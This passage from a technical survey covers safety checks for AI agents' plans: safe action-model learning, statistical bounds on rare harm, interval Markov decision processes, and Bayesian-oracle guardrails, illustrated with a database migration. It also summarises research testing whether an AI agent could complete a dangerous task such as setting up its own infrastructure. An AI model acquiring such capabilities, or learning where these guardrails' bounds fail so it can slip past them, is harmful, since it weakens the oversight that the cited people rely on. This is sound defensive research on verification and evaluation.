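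The resulting model is safe under two further assumptions: a literal has at most one triggering condition for each action, and the modeller knows the largest number of literals, n, that a condition can contain. If the tool skips locked records only when they are also large, n = 1 is too small. The number of possible conditions grows quickly with n. With ten facts, there are 21 for n = 1, 201 for n = 2 and 1,161 for n = 3. Mordoch and colleagues proved that the number of runs any safe learner needs can grow exponentially with n, because an untested combination of facts might trigger a harmful change. In most of the six planning domains that met their assumptions, the learned models solved most of the test problems.

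### Random effects and false readings

Suppose the platform removes snapshots after most deletions but not all. If a snapshot existed before only one recorded deletion, and it survived, the learner drops ¬S from the preconditions and adds no effect on S. The model then predicts that snapshots survive, which is usually false. An out-of-date status page that still lists a deleted snapshot leads to the same error.

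Juba and colleagues expected that the method could tolerate independent random errors in the readings if every fact has the same error rate or the rates are known, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. For actions with random effects, Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, guarantee a success rate close to that of past policies instead of exact prediction. They assume that chance affects different parts of the state independently. If the past policies lost the records in one migration in a hundred, matching their success rate would not satisfy a stricter limit on such losses.

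Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026) point out in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* that a single false reading can remove the correct hypothesis in methods based on elimination. When a hypothesis makes a wrong prediction, their algorithm, OHCAM, lowers its weight instead of removing it. OHCAM starts with simple hypotheses and adds conditions when the data require them, so it needs no fixed limit on the length of conditions. In their illustration, a robot learns that wiping a plate with a dirty sponge makes the plate dirtier. In six simulated domains, OHCAM solved substantially more tasks than the methods they compared it with, even with noisy readings. They also tried it on a robot arm.

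OHCAM returns the most probable model and favors simpler ones, which can be dangerous in a safety check. If every past copy ran on a night when no record was locked, "copying always produces a complete copy" and "copying produces a complete copy if no record is locked" fit the data equally well, however many copies there were. OHCAM gives more weight to the first hypothesis, under which the migration looks harmless, because it has fewer conditions. Safe learning would keep ¬L as a precondition and rule out copying while records are locked.

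### Facts that nobody observed

Incomplete observation can break the guarantee even if every reading is correct. Suppose an operator notes that a snapshot exists before a deletion but doesn't look for it afterwards. If the learner applies Rule 1 as usual, it drops ¬S from the preconditions. It adds no effect because it has no later reading, so the model again predicts that the snapshot survives.

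*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) restores the guarantee by applying the rules to a fact only when it was visible both before and after the action. In the example, ¬S stays a precondition until someone checks for the snapshot both before and after a deletion. If some fact is never visible, no safe model can permit any action, because any action might depend on that fact. Otherwise, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1/η, where η is the smallest probability that a fact is visible both before and after an action when it could rule out a false precondition. With three actions, three facts and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 456 runs under full observation. If each fact is independently visible in each state with probability 0.8, η is 0.64 and the bound rises to 712.

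A second algorithm, EPI-SAM, uses observations that the first discards. If a snapshot existed before step 2 of the migration and was gone after step 3, and nobody checked in between, the copy or the deletion must have removed it. EPI-SAM keeps that either-or statement and passes it to a conformant planner, which looks for a plan that works whichever action was responsible. The older SLAF algorithm, from *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014), similarly produces a formula describing all the transition models and states that fit partial observations. A checker could add such a formula to the equations it gives a logic solver.

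Recent methods learn from much poorer records. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) and *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) both address runs that lack information about actions as well as states. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) starts from images instead of lists of facts. In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026), a model counts as consistent with a sequence of states if, at every step, *some* action could have produced the change. This is a weak test for a safety check, because a model could pass even if it wrongly listed a snapshot's disappearance as an effect of the copying tool and listed deletion as harmless.

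### Facts that the model cannot represent

The learner can keep a precondition only if its vocabulary has a term for it. In the earlier example, all ten trial migrations ran on nights when no record was locked. If the vocabulary has a term for locked records, the model learned from those runs forbids copying while records are locked. Without that term, the model predicts a complete copy whether or not any records are locked. The version space doesn't collapse, because nothing in the ten runs contradicts that prediction. It would collapse only after a copy failed in a state that looked the same to the learner as the earlier ones, which may be too late.

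Including more facts reduces this risk but increases the number of runs needed, since each irrelevant fact remains a precondition until some run shows otherwise. The basic method also handles only facts that are true or false. *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) extends it to quantities, which could include free disk space. However, the learned model is safe only under certain conditions, and in some domains the worst-case number of runs may be impractical. The newer methods may still need a vocabulary. Jewett and colleagues give their learner the set of possible facts in advance, and *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* defines its candidate models over a given set of predicates, the templates from which facts are built.

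## Bounding the chance of harm from incomplete data

Most of the learning methods above rely on actions always having the same effect in the same circumstances. When effects vary by chance, harmless runs cannot show that harm is impossible, however many there are, but they do limit how probable it can be.

### One unknown probability

Suppose an action causes harm with a fixed but unknown probability p, independently on each run, and N runs have all been harmless. A record like that has probability (1 − p)^N, which shrinks as p grows. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

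p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For 300 clean runs the bound is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. A good approximation is 3/N, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is over many sets of runs. If p is above 1 per cent, fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 runs will be clean and so produce a bound that is too low. A clean set doesn't show that p has a 95 per cent chance of being below 1 per cent, because that would require a prior over the possible values of p.

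The standard method of maximum likelihood gives zero probability to a failure that has never happened. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites the reliability engineers Quigley and Revie, who consider this inadequate for anyone averse to risk.

For Unknown B, the engineer can count only copies made while a record was locked, so trial runs on quiet nights don't help. If the tool always treats locked records the same way, one such copy is enough to resolve Unknown B.

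The bound is more useful if the tool retries a locked record for a few seconds and skips it only if the lock lasts. Whether a copy is incomplete then depends partly on chance, and 300 complete copies made while records were locked limit the probability of an incomplete one to about 0.01. If A is true, the copy is the only safeguard, so the risk of losing the records is also at most 0.01, and the migration meets a ceiling of 0.02. To show that it meets a ceiling of 0.001, the engineer would need about 3,000 such copies.

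### The cost of certifying rare events

The number of runs needed grows in proportion to how rare the harm must be. A bound of one in a million requires about three million runs without harm, which would take more than 8,000 years at one migration a night. For a bound of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly three billion runs, even if none fails.

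A single failure further increases the number of runs needed. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates agents trained by trial and error, 45 runs without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. If one run fails, the number rises to 77. These figures assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. A tester who keeps adding runs until the bound looks good enough will be wrong more often than the stated confidence suggests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses *anytime-valid* bounds, which allow the tester to stop at any point but require slightly more runs.

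Engineers can also use fewer test runs by making failures more likely during testing and then correcting for the change. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes this technique, called importance sampling. Suppose a record is locked on one night in a thousand. An engineer locks one on purpose during each of 300 test copies, and every copy is complete. The failure probability on such nights is then at most about 1 per cent, so the chance that a locked record leaves the copy incomplete on a randomly chosen night is at most about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. Testing on ordinary nights would have taken about 300,000 complete copies to give the same bound. But the bound depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure being right, and it covers only failures related to locked records.

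Proof can replace some sampling. If analyzing the program's code determines the outcome for all inputs except a group whose total probability is below the permitted limit, no test runs are needed.

### Harm that takes several attempts

A bound on the risk from one attempt doesn't bound the risk from many, because an agent that keeps trying may get closer to the prohibited outcome each time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. It treats the task as a chain of k milestones. Testers start the agent from a prepared state just before each milestone, and if it never passes any of them, the result is a *clean sheet*.

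Let p be the probability of passing a milestone on one attempt, and B the number of attempts. When p is small enough, the probability of completing the whole chain is approximately

- Bp^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start, or
- (Bp)^k / k! if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed.

In one example, a task has four milestones, and the agent fails ten tests at each. If failures erase all progress, the probability of completing the task stays at or below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts, with 97.5 per cent confidence. A computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same test results support the 1 per cent limit for only 10 attempts.

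The calculation requires the tested probability to remain an upper limit whatever has happened earlier, so an average is not enough. Suppose a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed in one series out of ten, and every attempt fails in the other nine. Each milestone then has an average pass probability of 0.1. The chance of passing two milestones in two attempts is 0.1, whereas it would be 0.01 if the attempts were independent. The tests also can't show that the prepared states resemble the ones the agent will reach in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues treat this resemblance as a separate assumption.

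### Interval models and the worst-case recursion

A plan with several uncertain steps needs a bound for each step and a way to combine the bounds. An *interval Markov decision process* has a finite set of states, some of them forbidden, and a finite set of actions. For each state s, action a and possible next state s′, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. For each state and action, the lower limits must add to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, so that at least one probability distribution fits between them. Let Δ(s, a) be the set of distributions that fit.

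Researchers describe the choice from this set as a move by an imagined opponent called *nature*. To find the worst case, the checker assumes that nature always picks the distribution that makes harm most likely. Let F be the set of forbidden states, and let hₖ(s) be the largest possible probability of reaching F from s when the plan has k steps left. If s is in F, hₖ(s) = 1 for every k. Otherwise,

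h₀(s) = 0, and

hₖ(s) = max over P in Δ(s, a) of Σ P(s′) hₖ₋₁(s′),

where a is the action that the plan takes in s with k steps left, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The checker starts at the end of the plan and works backwards. This procedure is *robust value iteration*. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the smallest possible risk. If the plan leaves the choice of action open, the checker also takes the largest value over the available actions, because the agent might choose any of them.

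Suppose a step in the migration can lead to three states. In the first, the records are already lost, which has a harm value of 1. In the second, the copy is incomplete, and the rest of the plan loses the records with probability 0.3. In the third, the copy is complete, and nothing can go wrong after that.

| Next state | Harm value | Permitted probability | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
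| Records lost | 1 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Copy incomplete | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Copy complete | 0 | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| **Total risk** | | | **0.08** | **0.015** |

To find the worst case, the checker first assigns every state its lowest allowed probability. These add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. It raises the most harmful state to its upper limit of 0.02, leaving 0.23. It then raises the incomplete copy by 0.15 to its upper limit of 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.08 to the complete copy. The risk is 0.02 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.08. For the best case, it gives the whole 0.25 to the complete copy, and the risk is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015.

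This step would be allowed under a ceiling of 0.1, ruled out under 0.01, and left undecided under 0.05. Better evidence about the *harmless* state can also lower the bound. If the lower limit for a complete copy were 0.85 instead of 0.7, only 0.1 would be left to distribute, and the largest possible risk would fall to 0.059.

Filling the states in order of harm always finds the worst distribution. This distribution lies at a corner of the set of permitted distributions, so the method avoids having to check every corner, and there can be a huge number of them. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of corners in one family of examples. With 21 possible next states, there are almost 3.9 million.

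### From single intervals to the whole model

A model may contain millions of intervals, each of which could be wrong. If each of m intervals has at most a chance β of missing the true probability, the chance that at least one misses is at most mβ. This rule, the *union bound*, holds even if the errors are related. For ten intervals, it guarantees only 50 per cent confidence in the whole model when each interval has 95 per cent confidence, and 95 per cent when each has 99.5 per cent. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the recursion adds no further statistical error.

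The number of runs needed per interval grows fairly slowly with the number of intervals. After N clean runs, the upper bound is about ln(1/β)/N. Keeping 95 per cent confidence in the whole model while going from one interval to a million raises ln(1/β) from 3.0 to 16.8, so each interval needs 5.6 times as many runs to give the same bound. Collecting separate data for every state and action usually adds more work than this increase does.

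The recursion also allows probabilities to differ between states and actions, and to change each time the run returns to the same state and action. A real tool may have one fixed failure probability. The bound still holds in that case, because the recursion allows constant probabilities too, but it may be much too high.

Suppose the agent first tries the copying tool on a test volume. It copies the real records and deletes the originals only if the test copy is complete, and it has no snapshot to fall back on. The records are lost if the tool works on the test and then fails on the real copy. If the tool fails with a fixed probability q between 0.1 and 0.9, the risk is (1 − q)q, which is never more than 0.25. The interval model lets the failure probability differ between the two copies, so the worst case is 0.1 for the test and 0.9 for the real copy, which gives a risk of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.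 If the tool either always works or always fails, the true risk is zero because the test would reveal the fault, but an interval model can't take account of the test result.

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) notes that these separate choices are needed to keep the calculation tractable. The separate choices also make the bound valid when the failure rate drifts during the plan, provided it stays within its interval.

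These intervals do not account for an unknown dependence between steps. If flaws A and B each have the interval 0 to 0.2, the recursion gives 0.04 as the upper limit on the chance of both, the same as the earlier limit for independent flaws. If the flaws always occur together, that chance could be as high as 0.2. The interval for step 3 has to hold *given that the copy is incomplete*, and a survey that counts each flaw separately can't provide that interval.

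### A drone and a satellite

Badings and colleagues built interval models for vehicles that must reach a goal without entering unsafe regions. They assumed that they knew exactly how each vehicle responds to its controls, but not the distribution of disturbances such as gusts of wind. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and velocities into regions, each of which becomes a state.
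2. Define actions that steer towards the centre of a region. The model allows an action only if it is possible from every point in the starting region.
3. Take N samples of the disturbance, add each one to the centre, and count how many of the resulting points fall in each region.
4. Turn the counts into probability intervals.
5. Find the policy with the highest guaranteed probability of success. If this is too low but the best case would be good enough, collect more samples and repeat.

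Because the disturbance doesn't depend on the vehicle's state, the same N samples can be used for every action. Like the safe action models in the previous section, this model may leave out actions the vehicle could take, which reduces performance but not safety.

In the drone test, the researchers divided the space into 25,515 regions and required a success probability of 0.75 over 64 time steps. They started with 25 samples and doubled the number repeatedly up to 12,800. The guaranteed success probability reached 0.75 at 3,200 samples. For comparison, they also built models that treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, then simulated each controller 10,000 times in strong turbulence. The controllers based on exact probabilities succeeded much less often than their models predicted, while those based on intervals consistently succeeded at least as often as guaranteed.

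The simulations are good evidence for using intervals, but the formal guarantee in the drone test is weak. Each interval had up to a 0.01 chance of being wrong, and there were so many intervals that the union bound on the chance of at least one error is far above 1, so it provides no confidence in the model as a whole.

The satellite test shows how much computation a proper allowance requires. One satellite had to approach another while avoiding a third, in a model with 158,125 regions. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole model, each interval could have at most a 7.86 × 10⁻⁹ chance of being wrong. With 3,200 samples, the model had about 339 million transitions. With 20,000 samples, it had 560 million, and a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory could not solve it.

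Badings and colleagues therefore also used a version that merges states with similar chances of success. With 3,200 samples, it guaranteed a 56 per cent chance of success, while the satellite succeeded in 74 per cent of simulations. The calculation that gave 95 per cent confidence for the original model does not automatically apply to this version, which has its own confidence formula, in which the number of intervals grows with the number of time steps.

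A more serious problem for a safety check is that the method sets the probability of reaching a region to zero if no sample falls in it. An unsafe region that the samples missed then adds nothing to the calculated risk. With 3,200 samples and the satellite's error chance, the paper's own interval formula would give such a region an upper limit of about 0.85 per cent. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that regions no sample reached can't be reached. To account for rare harm, a checker could instead keep one upper limit for all the unsafe regions together, so that the allowance doesn't grow with the number of regions.

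The rule for allowing actions can also be too strict. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the controls shift the vehicle by amounts that don't line up with the grid. No single centre is reachable from every point of a region, so the model allows no actions. The paper's method instead lets an action aim at a group of neighbouring regions. The result then depends on where in the region the vehicle starts, and the model represents this with a set of distributions. The method still requires the vehicle's dynamics to be known.

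### When the dynamics are unknown

If nobody knows how the system responds to its controls, the checker has to infer the response at points without data. This is impossible without some limit on how abruptly the response can change, because the system could behave differently at every untested point.

A *Lipschitz bound* is one such limit, a number L such that moving the starting point by a distance r moves the result by at most Lr. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) needs only such a bound and a set of observations, each recording a state, a control input and the next state. The observations don't have to include the disturbance. Suppose L is 2 and a drone starts 0.1 metres from a recorded starting point. With the same input and the same gust of wind, it must end up within 0.2 metres of the recorded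 result.

The method replaces each recorded result with the set of places the system could have reached from anywhere in the starting region. It calculates the upper bound on the chance of ending in a forbidden region from the number of sets that touch that region, and the lower bound from the number that lie wholly inside it. Suppose that none of 300 recorded results is in the forbidden region, but six of the sets touch it. The 95 per cent upper bound is then about 4 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent that the recorded results alone would give. Dividing the regions into smaller cells makes the sets smaller and the intervals narrower.

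The guarantee fails if the assumed L is too small, and the data alone can't rule this out, since a sudden change could lie between two observations. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, lists known Lipschitz constants as a common requirement of methods that build models directly from data. Researchers can estimate L from observations, but only under further assumptions about smoothness. There is often a physical reason to assume such a limit, but often no equivalent reason in software, where one locked record or one changed character in a command can alter the whole result. These methods therefore suit drones better than database migrations. *DARSY* (2026) is a recent software tool for data-driven modelling of this kind.

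*Gaussian process regression* fits a function to noisy data and gives a margin of uncertainty at every point, usually wider where data are scarce. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) presents an early verification method based on it. The system it covers is deterministic and only the measurements are noisy, so the margin represents ignorance about a fixed function rather than randomness in the system.

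Their method uses a theorem stating that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays within a calculated margin of the fitted one at every point of a given set. Let ε be this margin and n the number of coordinates that describe a state. To bound the probability of moving from one region to another, they compare the predicted results with two altered versions of the target region:

- If the prediction from every starting point lies inside the target even after the target has been *shrunk* by ε, the probability is at least (1 − δ)ⁿ.
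- If the prediction from every starting point lies outside the target even after it has been *enlarged* by ε, the probability is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

With two coordinates and δ = 0.01, these limits are about 0.98 and 0.02. If some predictions fall close to the edge of the target, the interval may run from 0 to 1.

The user must supply limits on the size of the measurement errors and on the complexity of the true function, with complexity measured in a way that depends on the type of curve being fitted. The second limit implies a Lipschitz bound, so this approach also relies on a smoothness assumption that the data can't fully test.

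Jackson and colleagues tested the method on simulated two-dimensional systems, using 1,000 data points and a square safe area divided into 1,024 cells. For some starting cells, the method guaranteed that the system would stay in the safe area for ten steps. For others, the probability of staying safe could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The results depended heavily on the margin ε. A small margin gives little confidence that the true function lies within it, and the guaranteed area shrank to almost nothing as ε was reduced. If the margin is too large for the cells, no prediction can fall inside a shrunken target.

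The recursion also makes the bound more conservative, because it can count the same possible error more than once. Over ten steps with a lower limit of 0.98 each, it gives a guaranteed probability of about 0.82. But in a system with only one action, the fitted function is either within the margin everywhere or it isn't, so the theorem supports 0.98 for all ten steps together.

### Rules about order and repetition

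The recursion deals with forbidden states, but a prohibition can also concern the order of events. One example is the rule against deleting the old volume before a comparison has found every record on the new server. A checker can handle this rule with an *automaton*, a small state machine that tracks the relevant history. It needs three states: no successful comparison yet, comparison successful, and rule broken. The checker pairs each state of the interval model with a state of the automaton, treats every pair that contains "rule broken" as forbidden, and runs the recursion as before.

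Rules about behaviour that continues indefinitely, such as "the nightly backup must succeed again and again, for ever", are harder. For these rules, it matters a great deal whether a probability interval includes zero. If the backup succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.5 each night, it is certain to succeed infinitely often, wherever in that range each night's probability falls. If the lower limit is zero, the probability could be zero every night, and the backup would then never succeed.

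Bahmani and colleagues call an interval model *stable* if every transition is either impossible or has a lower probability limit above zero. They show that for stable models the checker can use the same automata as for models with exact probabilities, and that the remaining step is to find the probability of reaching certain states. Unstable models are more like a game against an opponent. Checking them requires automata that can make their choices as events unfold, whatever the opponent does next, and in general takes much more computation.

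The researchers tested two algorithms on stable models of a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 7,200 states and almost 15 million transitions. One algorithm narrows the gap between a lower and an upper value. The other repeatedly improves nature's choices and finds the best policy against them. It converged after about five rounds in a model with 1,600 states. Both algorithms handled a range of long-run rules, and took longer on larger models and more complex rules.

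The drone and spacecraft models came from the method of Badings and colleagues, which sets the probability of unobserved transitions to zero. This helps make the models stable, but it also removes harmful events that the samples missed. If the modeller instead assigns a probability interval of 0 to 3/N to a disaster that never occurred in N runs, the model is unstable. The recursion for a plan with a fixed number of steps still works, but for long-run rules the checker can no longer rely on the faster methods.

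## Bounding the risk when rival theories fit the data

Interval models can't represent one hidden flaw affecting several steps at once. A checker can instead keep whole candidate models and weigh each by how well it fits the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive bounds on the risk of harm for this case, calling each candidate model a *theory*. A theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory.

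### Why an average can hide the danger

The obvious estimate of risk is the weighted average of the risks the theories predict. With the earlier weights for independent flaws (0.76 for neither, 0.19 for A only, 0.04 for B only and 0.01 for both), this average is 0.01 for the migration, which is below a ceiling of 0.02.

The risk of 0.01 is a weighted average over four theories. Three of them give a risk of zero, and the fourth, in which the platform has both flaws, gives a risk of 1. If the fourth theory is true, the plan will destroy the records, and the check passed it only because that theory had little weight.

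Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the data equally well, though only one member is right and nobody knows which. Averaging gives each member one vote, which works only if most of them agree with the correct member about the danger. Using the highest predicted risk avoids this problem, because it can't be lower than the correct member's prediction. Since real theories are not equally credible, the checker should first drop those that the data have made implausible.

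The average is a good measure when the weights are well founded. If many platforms had the flaws in these proportions, about one migration in a hundred would lose its records, and an insurer might need only that figure. The average is less useful when a rule limits the risk on *this* platform, or when the weights are partly guesswork. An engineer who took the 0.05 for B from a small survey can't put much trust in the 0.01 calculated from it.

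### The result for independent data

The simplest result assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior weight, and that no two theories make identical predictions about the data. Under these assumptions, the weight of the true theory approaches 1 as observations accumulate, so from some point on it exceeds the weight of every rival.

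Suppose the copying tool completes half of the copies it makes while records are locked, but according to a rival theory it completes nine in ten. Each complete copy multiplies the odds in favour of the true theory over the rival by 5/9, and each incomplete copy multiplies them by 5, so the geometric average is 5/3 per copy. After 20 copies, the odds have typically grown by a factor of about 27,000.

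The checker doesn't know which theory is true, so it picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Let w(τ) be the weight of a theory, h(τ) the probability of harm it predicts, and τ* the true theory. Once the truth has the largest weight,

w(τ*) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*) h(τ*).

The first step holds because no theory has more weight than the true theory, τ*, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product w(τ)h(τ). Dividing by w(τ*) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the risk under the chosen theory is at least the true risk.

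In the migration, the products are 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, so the rule picks "both" and gives a risk of 1. It would do the same even if "both" had a weight of one in a billion, because the other products are exactly zero. If the other theories each allowed a 0.001 risk from, say, disk failure, the rule would stop picking "both" once the weight of "both" fell well below a thousandth.

The theorem doesn't specify when the true theory will become the most probable, so nobody can be sure at a given moment that the bound already holds. Its conditions are also hard to meet. Records of copying alone can't separate "neither" from "A only" because both theories predict the same copies, so the odds between them stay at four to one however many copies the engineer observes. The data also aren't independent if an agent learns from its results and changes what it does next.

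### How far the weight of the truth can fall

For data of any kind, Bengio and colleagues prove the weaker result that the weight of the true theory is unlikely to fall very far, though it may never approach 1. The proof tracks W, the inverse of that weight. W grows when the data happen to be misleading, but under the true theory it never grows on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

Let wⱼ be the current weight of theory j, Pⱼ(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and w* and P* the same quantities for the truth. Bayes' rule gives the new value of W for each z, and its average is

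Σ P*(z) × [Σⱼ wⱼ Pⱼ(z)] / [w* P*(z)] ≤ (1/w*) Σⱼ wⱼ Σ Pⱼ(z) = 1/w*.

P*(z) cancels, each theory's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the weights. This leaves the current value of W. The sign is ≤ because the first sum covers only observations that are possible under the truth.

For example, if the two theories about the copying tool each start with a weight of ½, W starts at 2. A complete copy lowers the true theory's weight to 5/14 and raises W to 2.8. An incomplete copy raises that weight to 5/6 and lowers W to 1.2. Since the tool really completes half of its copies, W still averages exactly 2 after one copy.

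*Ville's inequality* then limits the probability that W ever reaches a high level. If a supermartingale starts at W₀ and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most W₀/λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a one-in-twenty chance of multiplying by 20, an investor could buy the share, sell it when that happened and make a profit on average.

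Setting λ to W₀/δ gives the main result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. Suppose the theory "both" is true and has a prior weight of 0.01. If δ is 0.05, the probability that its weight never falls below 0.0005 is at least 95 per cent. The checker can therefore look at the weights after every observation without weakening this guarantee. The result holds even if the data are not independent or the theories make the same predictions.

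No general argument could tighten the limit much. Suppose the first observation has probability 0.05 under the true theory and probability 1 under the rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. That observation occurs in one case out of twenty, and when it does, the weight of the true theory drops from 0.01 to about 0.0005 and stays there.

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

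This limit directly gives a very loose bound on harm. The checker divides the largest product of weight and predicted harm by δ times the prior weight of the truth. In the migration, that is 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.01) = 20, which is useless as a bound on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

The checker can get a tighter bound by discarding the implausible theories and taking the maximum over the rest. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. Before any data, the theories in the migration example have these shares.

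| Theory | Weight | Running total | Share of the total | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 | keep | keep | 0 |
| A only | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.20 | keep | keep | 0 |
| B only | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | drop | keep | 0 |
| Both | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | drop | keep | 1 |

The check passes the plan at α = 0.05, where the largest predicted harm is 0, but rejects it at α = 0.01, where the largest predicted harm is 1.

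By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the truth at every moment. When it does, the largest harm in the set is at least the true harm for every action the agent might propose. If "both" is true and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005 for the theorem to apply. The check with α = 0.01 rejects the plan, but without the theorem's guarantee, since a few misleading observations could push "both" out of the set.

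Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows the true theory's prior weight. A user can still work out which theories a given α protects against, which are those with a prior weight above α/δ. With δ = 0.05, setting α to 0.01 protects only against theories with a prior weight above 0.2. In the migration, only "neither" meets that condition. Setting α to 0.05 raises the threshold to 1, so it protects against none, because no weight exceeds 1.

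Data can change the verdict in either direction. Suppose an engineer deletes an empty test volume and its snapshot disappears. That leaves "A only" with a weight of 0.95 and "both" with 0.05, so even the check with α = 0.05 now keeps "both" and rejects the plan it passed before. If instead the engineer sees the tool complete a copy while records are locked, that rules out the two theories that contain B, and the plan passes at any α.

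A smaller α means more theories to examine, but the number is always finite. When the leading theory has a weight of 0.76 and α = 0.0005, the set can hold at most 549 theories.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a ten-armed *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Each arm had a visible list of ten features, all 0 or 1. One hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determined which features added to the reward. An arm's reward was the number of its features that counted, plus random noise. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists was treated as a theory, and all started with equal weight.

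If a single reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent preferred arms that looked profitable, so its goal conflicted directly with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail removed every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a threshold C, and the episode stopped if no arm was left. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails:

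- One used the rule for independent data, although these data were not independent.
- Another took the maximum over the set chosen by α.
- The averaging guardrail used the weighted average over all theories.
- The "cheating" guardrail knew the true theory.

With α close to 1, the set shrank to the leading theory and at most a few others. The guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more reward up to a point, but with C = 0.1 so many episodes ended early that the reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as this. For intermediate values of α, the results were similar to those of the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

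Even with the cheating guardrail, there were many explosions at C = 0.1. If every arm the agent chose had a 0.1 chance of exploding, the chance of at least one explosion within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent.

The researchers also measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger α, it held much more often than the theorem promises, but that overall rate is misleading because the good results came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large.

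The experiment shows the trade-off clearly, but it is a weak test of the argument against averaging. That argument concerns cases where the checker has given the true theory too little weight. Here the researchers drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the weights in the average were correct. Each theory also has a prior of only 1/1,024, so the theorem requires an α below about 0.00005 for 95 per cent confidence, and in that range a guardrail rejects nearly everything.

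### When the truth is not among the theories

All these bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show that otherwise the checker's beliefs may never settle. Suppose the tool completes exactly half of its copies, but the only two theories with any weight put the figure at 90 and 10 per cent. Each complete copy multiplies the odds for the first theory by nine, and each incomplete copy divides them by nine. A surplus of three complete copies gives odds of 729 to 1. The surplus rises and falls at random, so the checker keeps switching from near certainty in one theory to near certainty in the other.

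With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. In this example the two theories are equally close, so it does not concentrate on either one. But a theory that predicts the data best may still be wrong about harm, like the earlier model that had no term for the encryption key.

One response is to make the list of theories enormous. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes a prior that halves for each extra bit in a theory's description, so that every theory anyone can write down has some weight. The true theory is then much more likely to be on the list, but its prior weight is tiny. A true theory that takes 100 bits to describe starts with a weight of about 10^−30, and α must be 20 times smaller still for 95 per cent confidence. The set then contains a vast number of theories, and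 for almost any plan, some of them will probably predict disaster.

Earlier data can ease this problem. After a long period of safe observation, the updated weights on the theories can serve as the new prior, and by then the true theory may have substantial weight. This helps only if the observations distinguish the true theory from its rivals.

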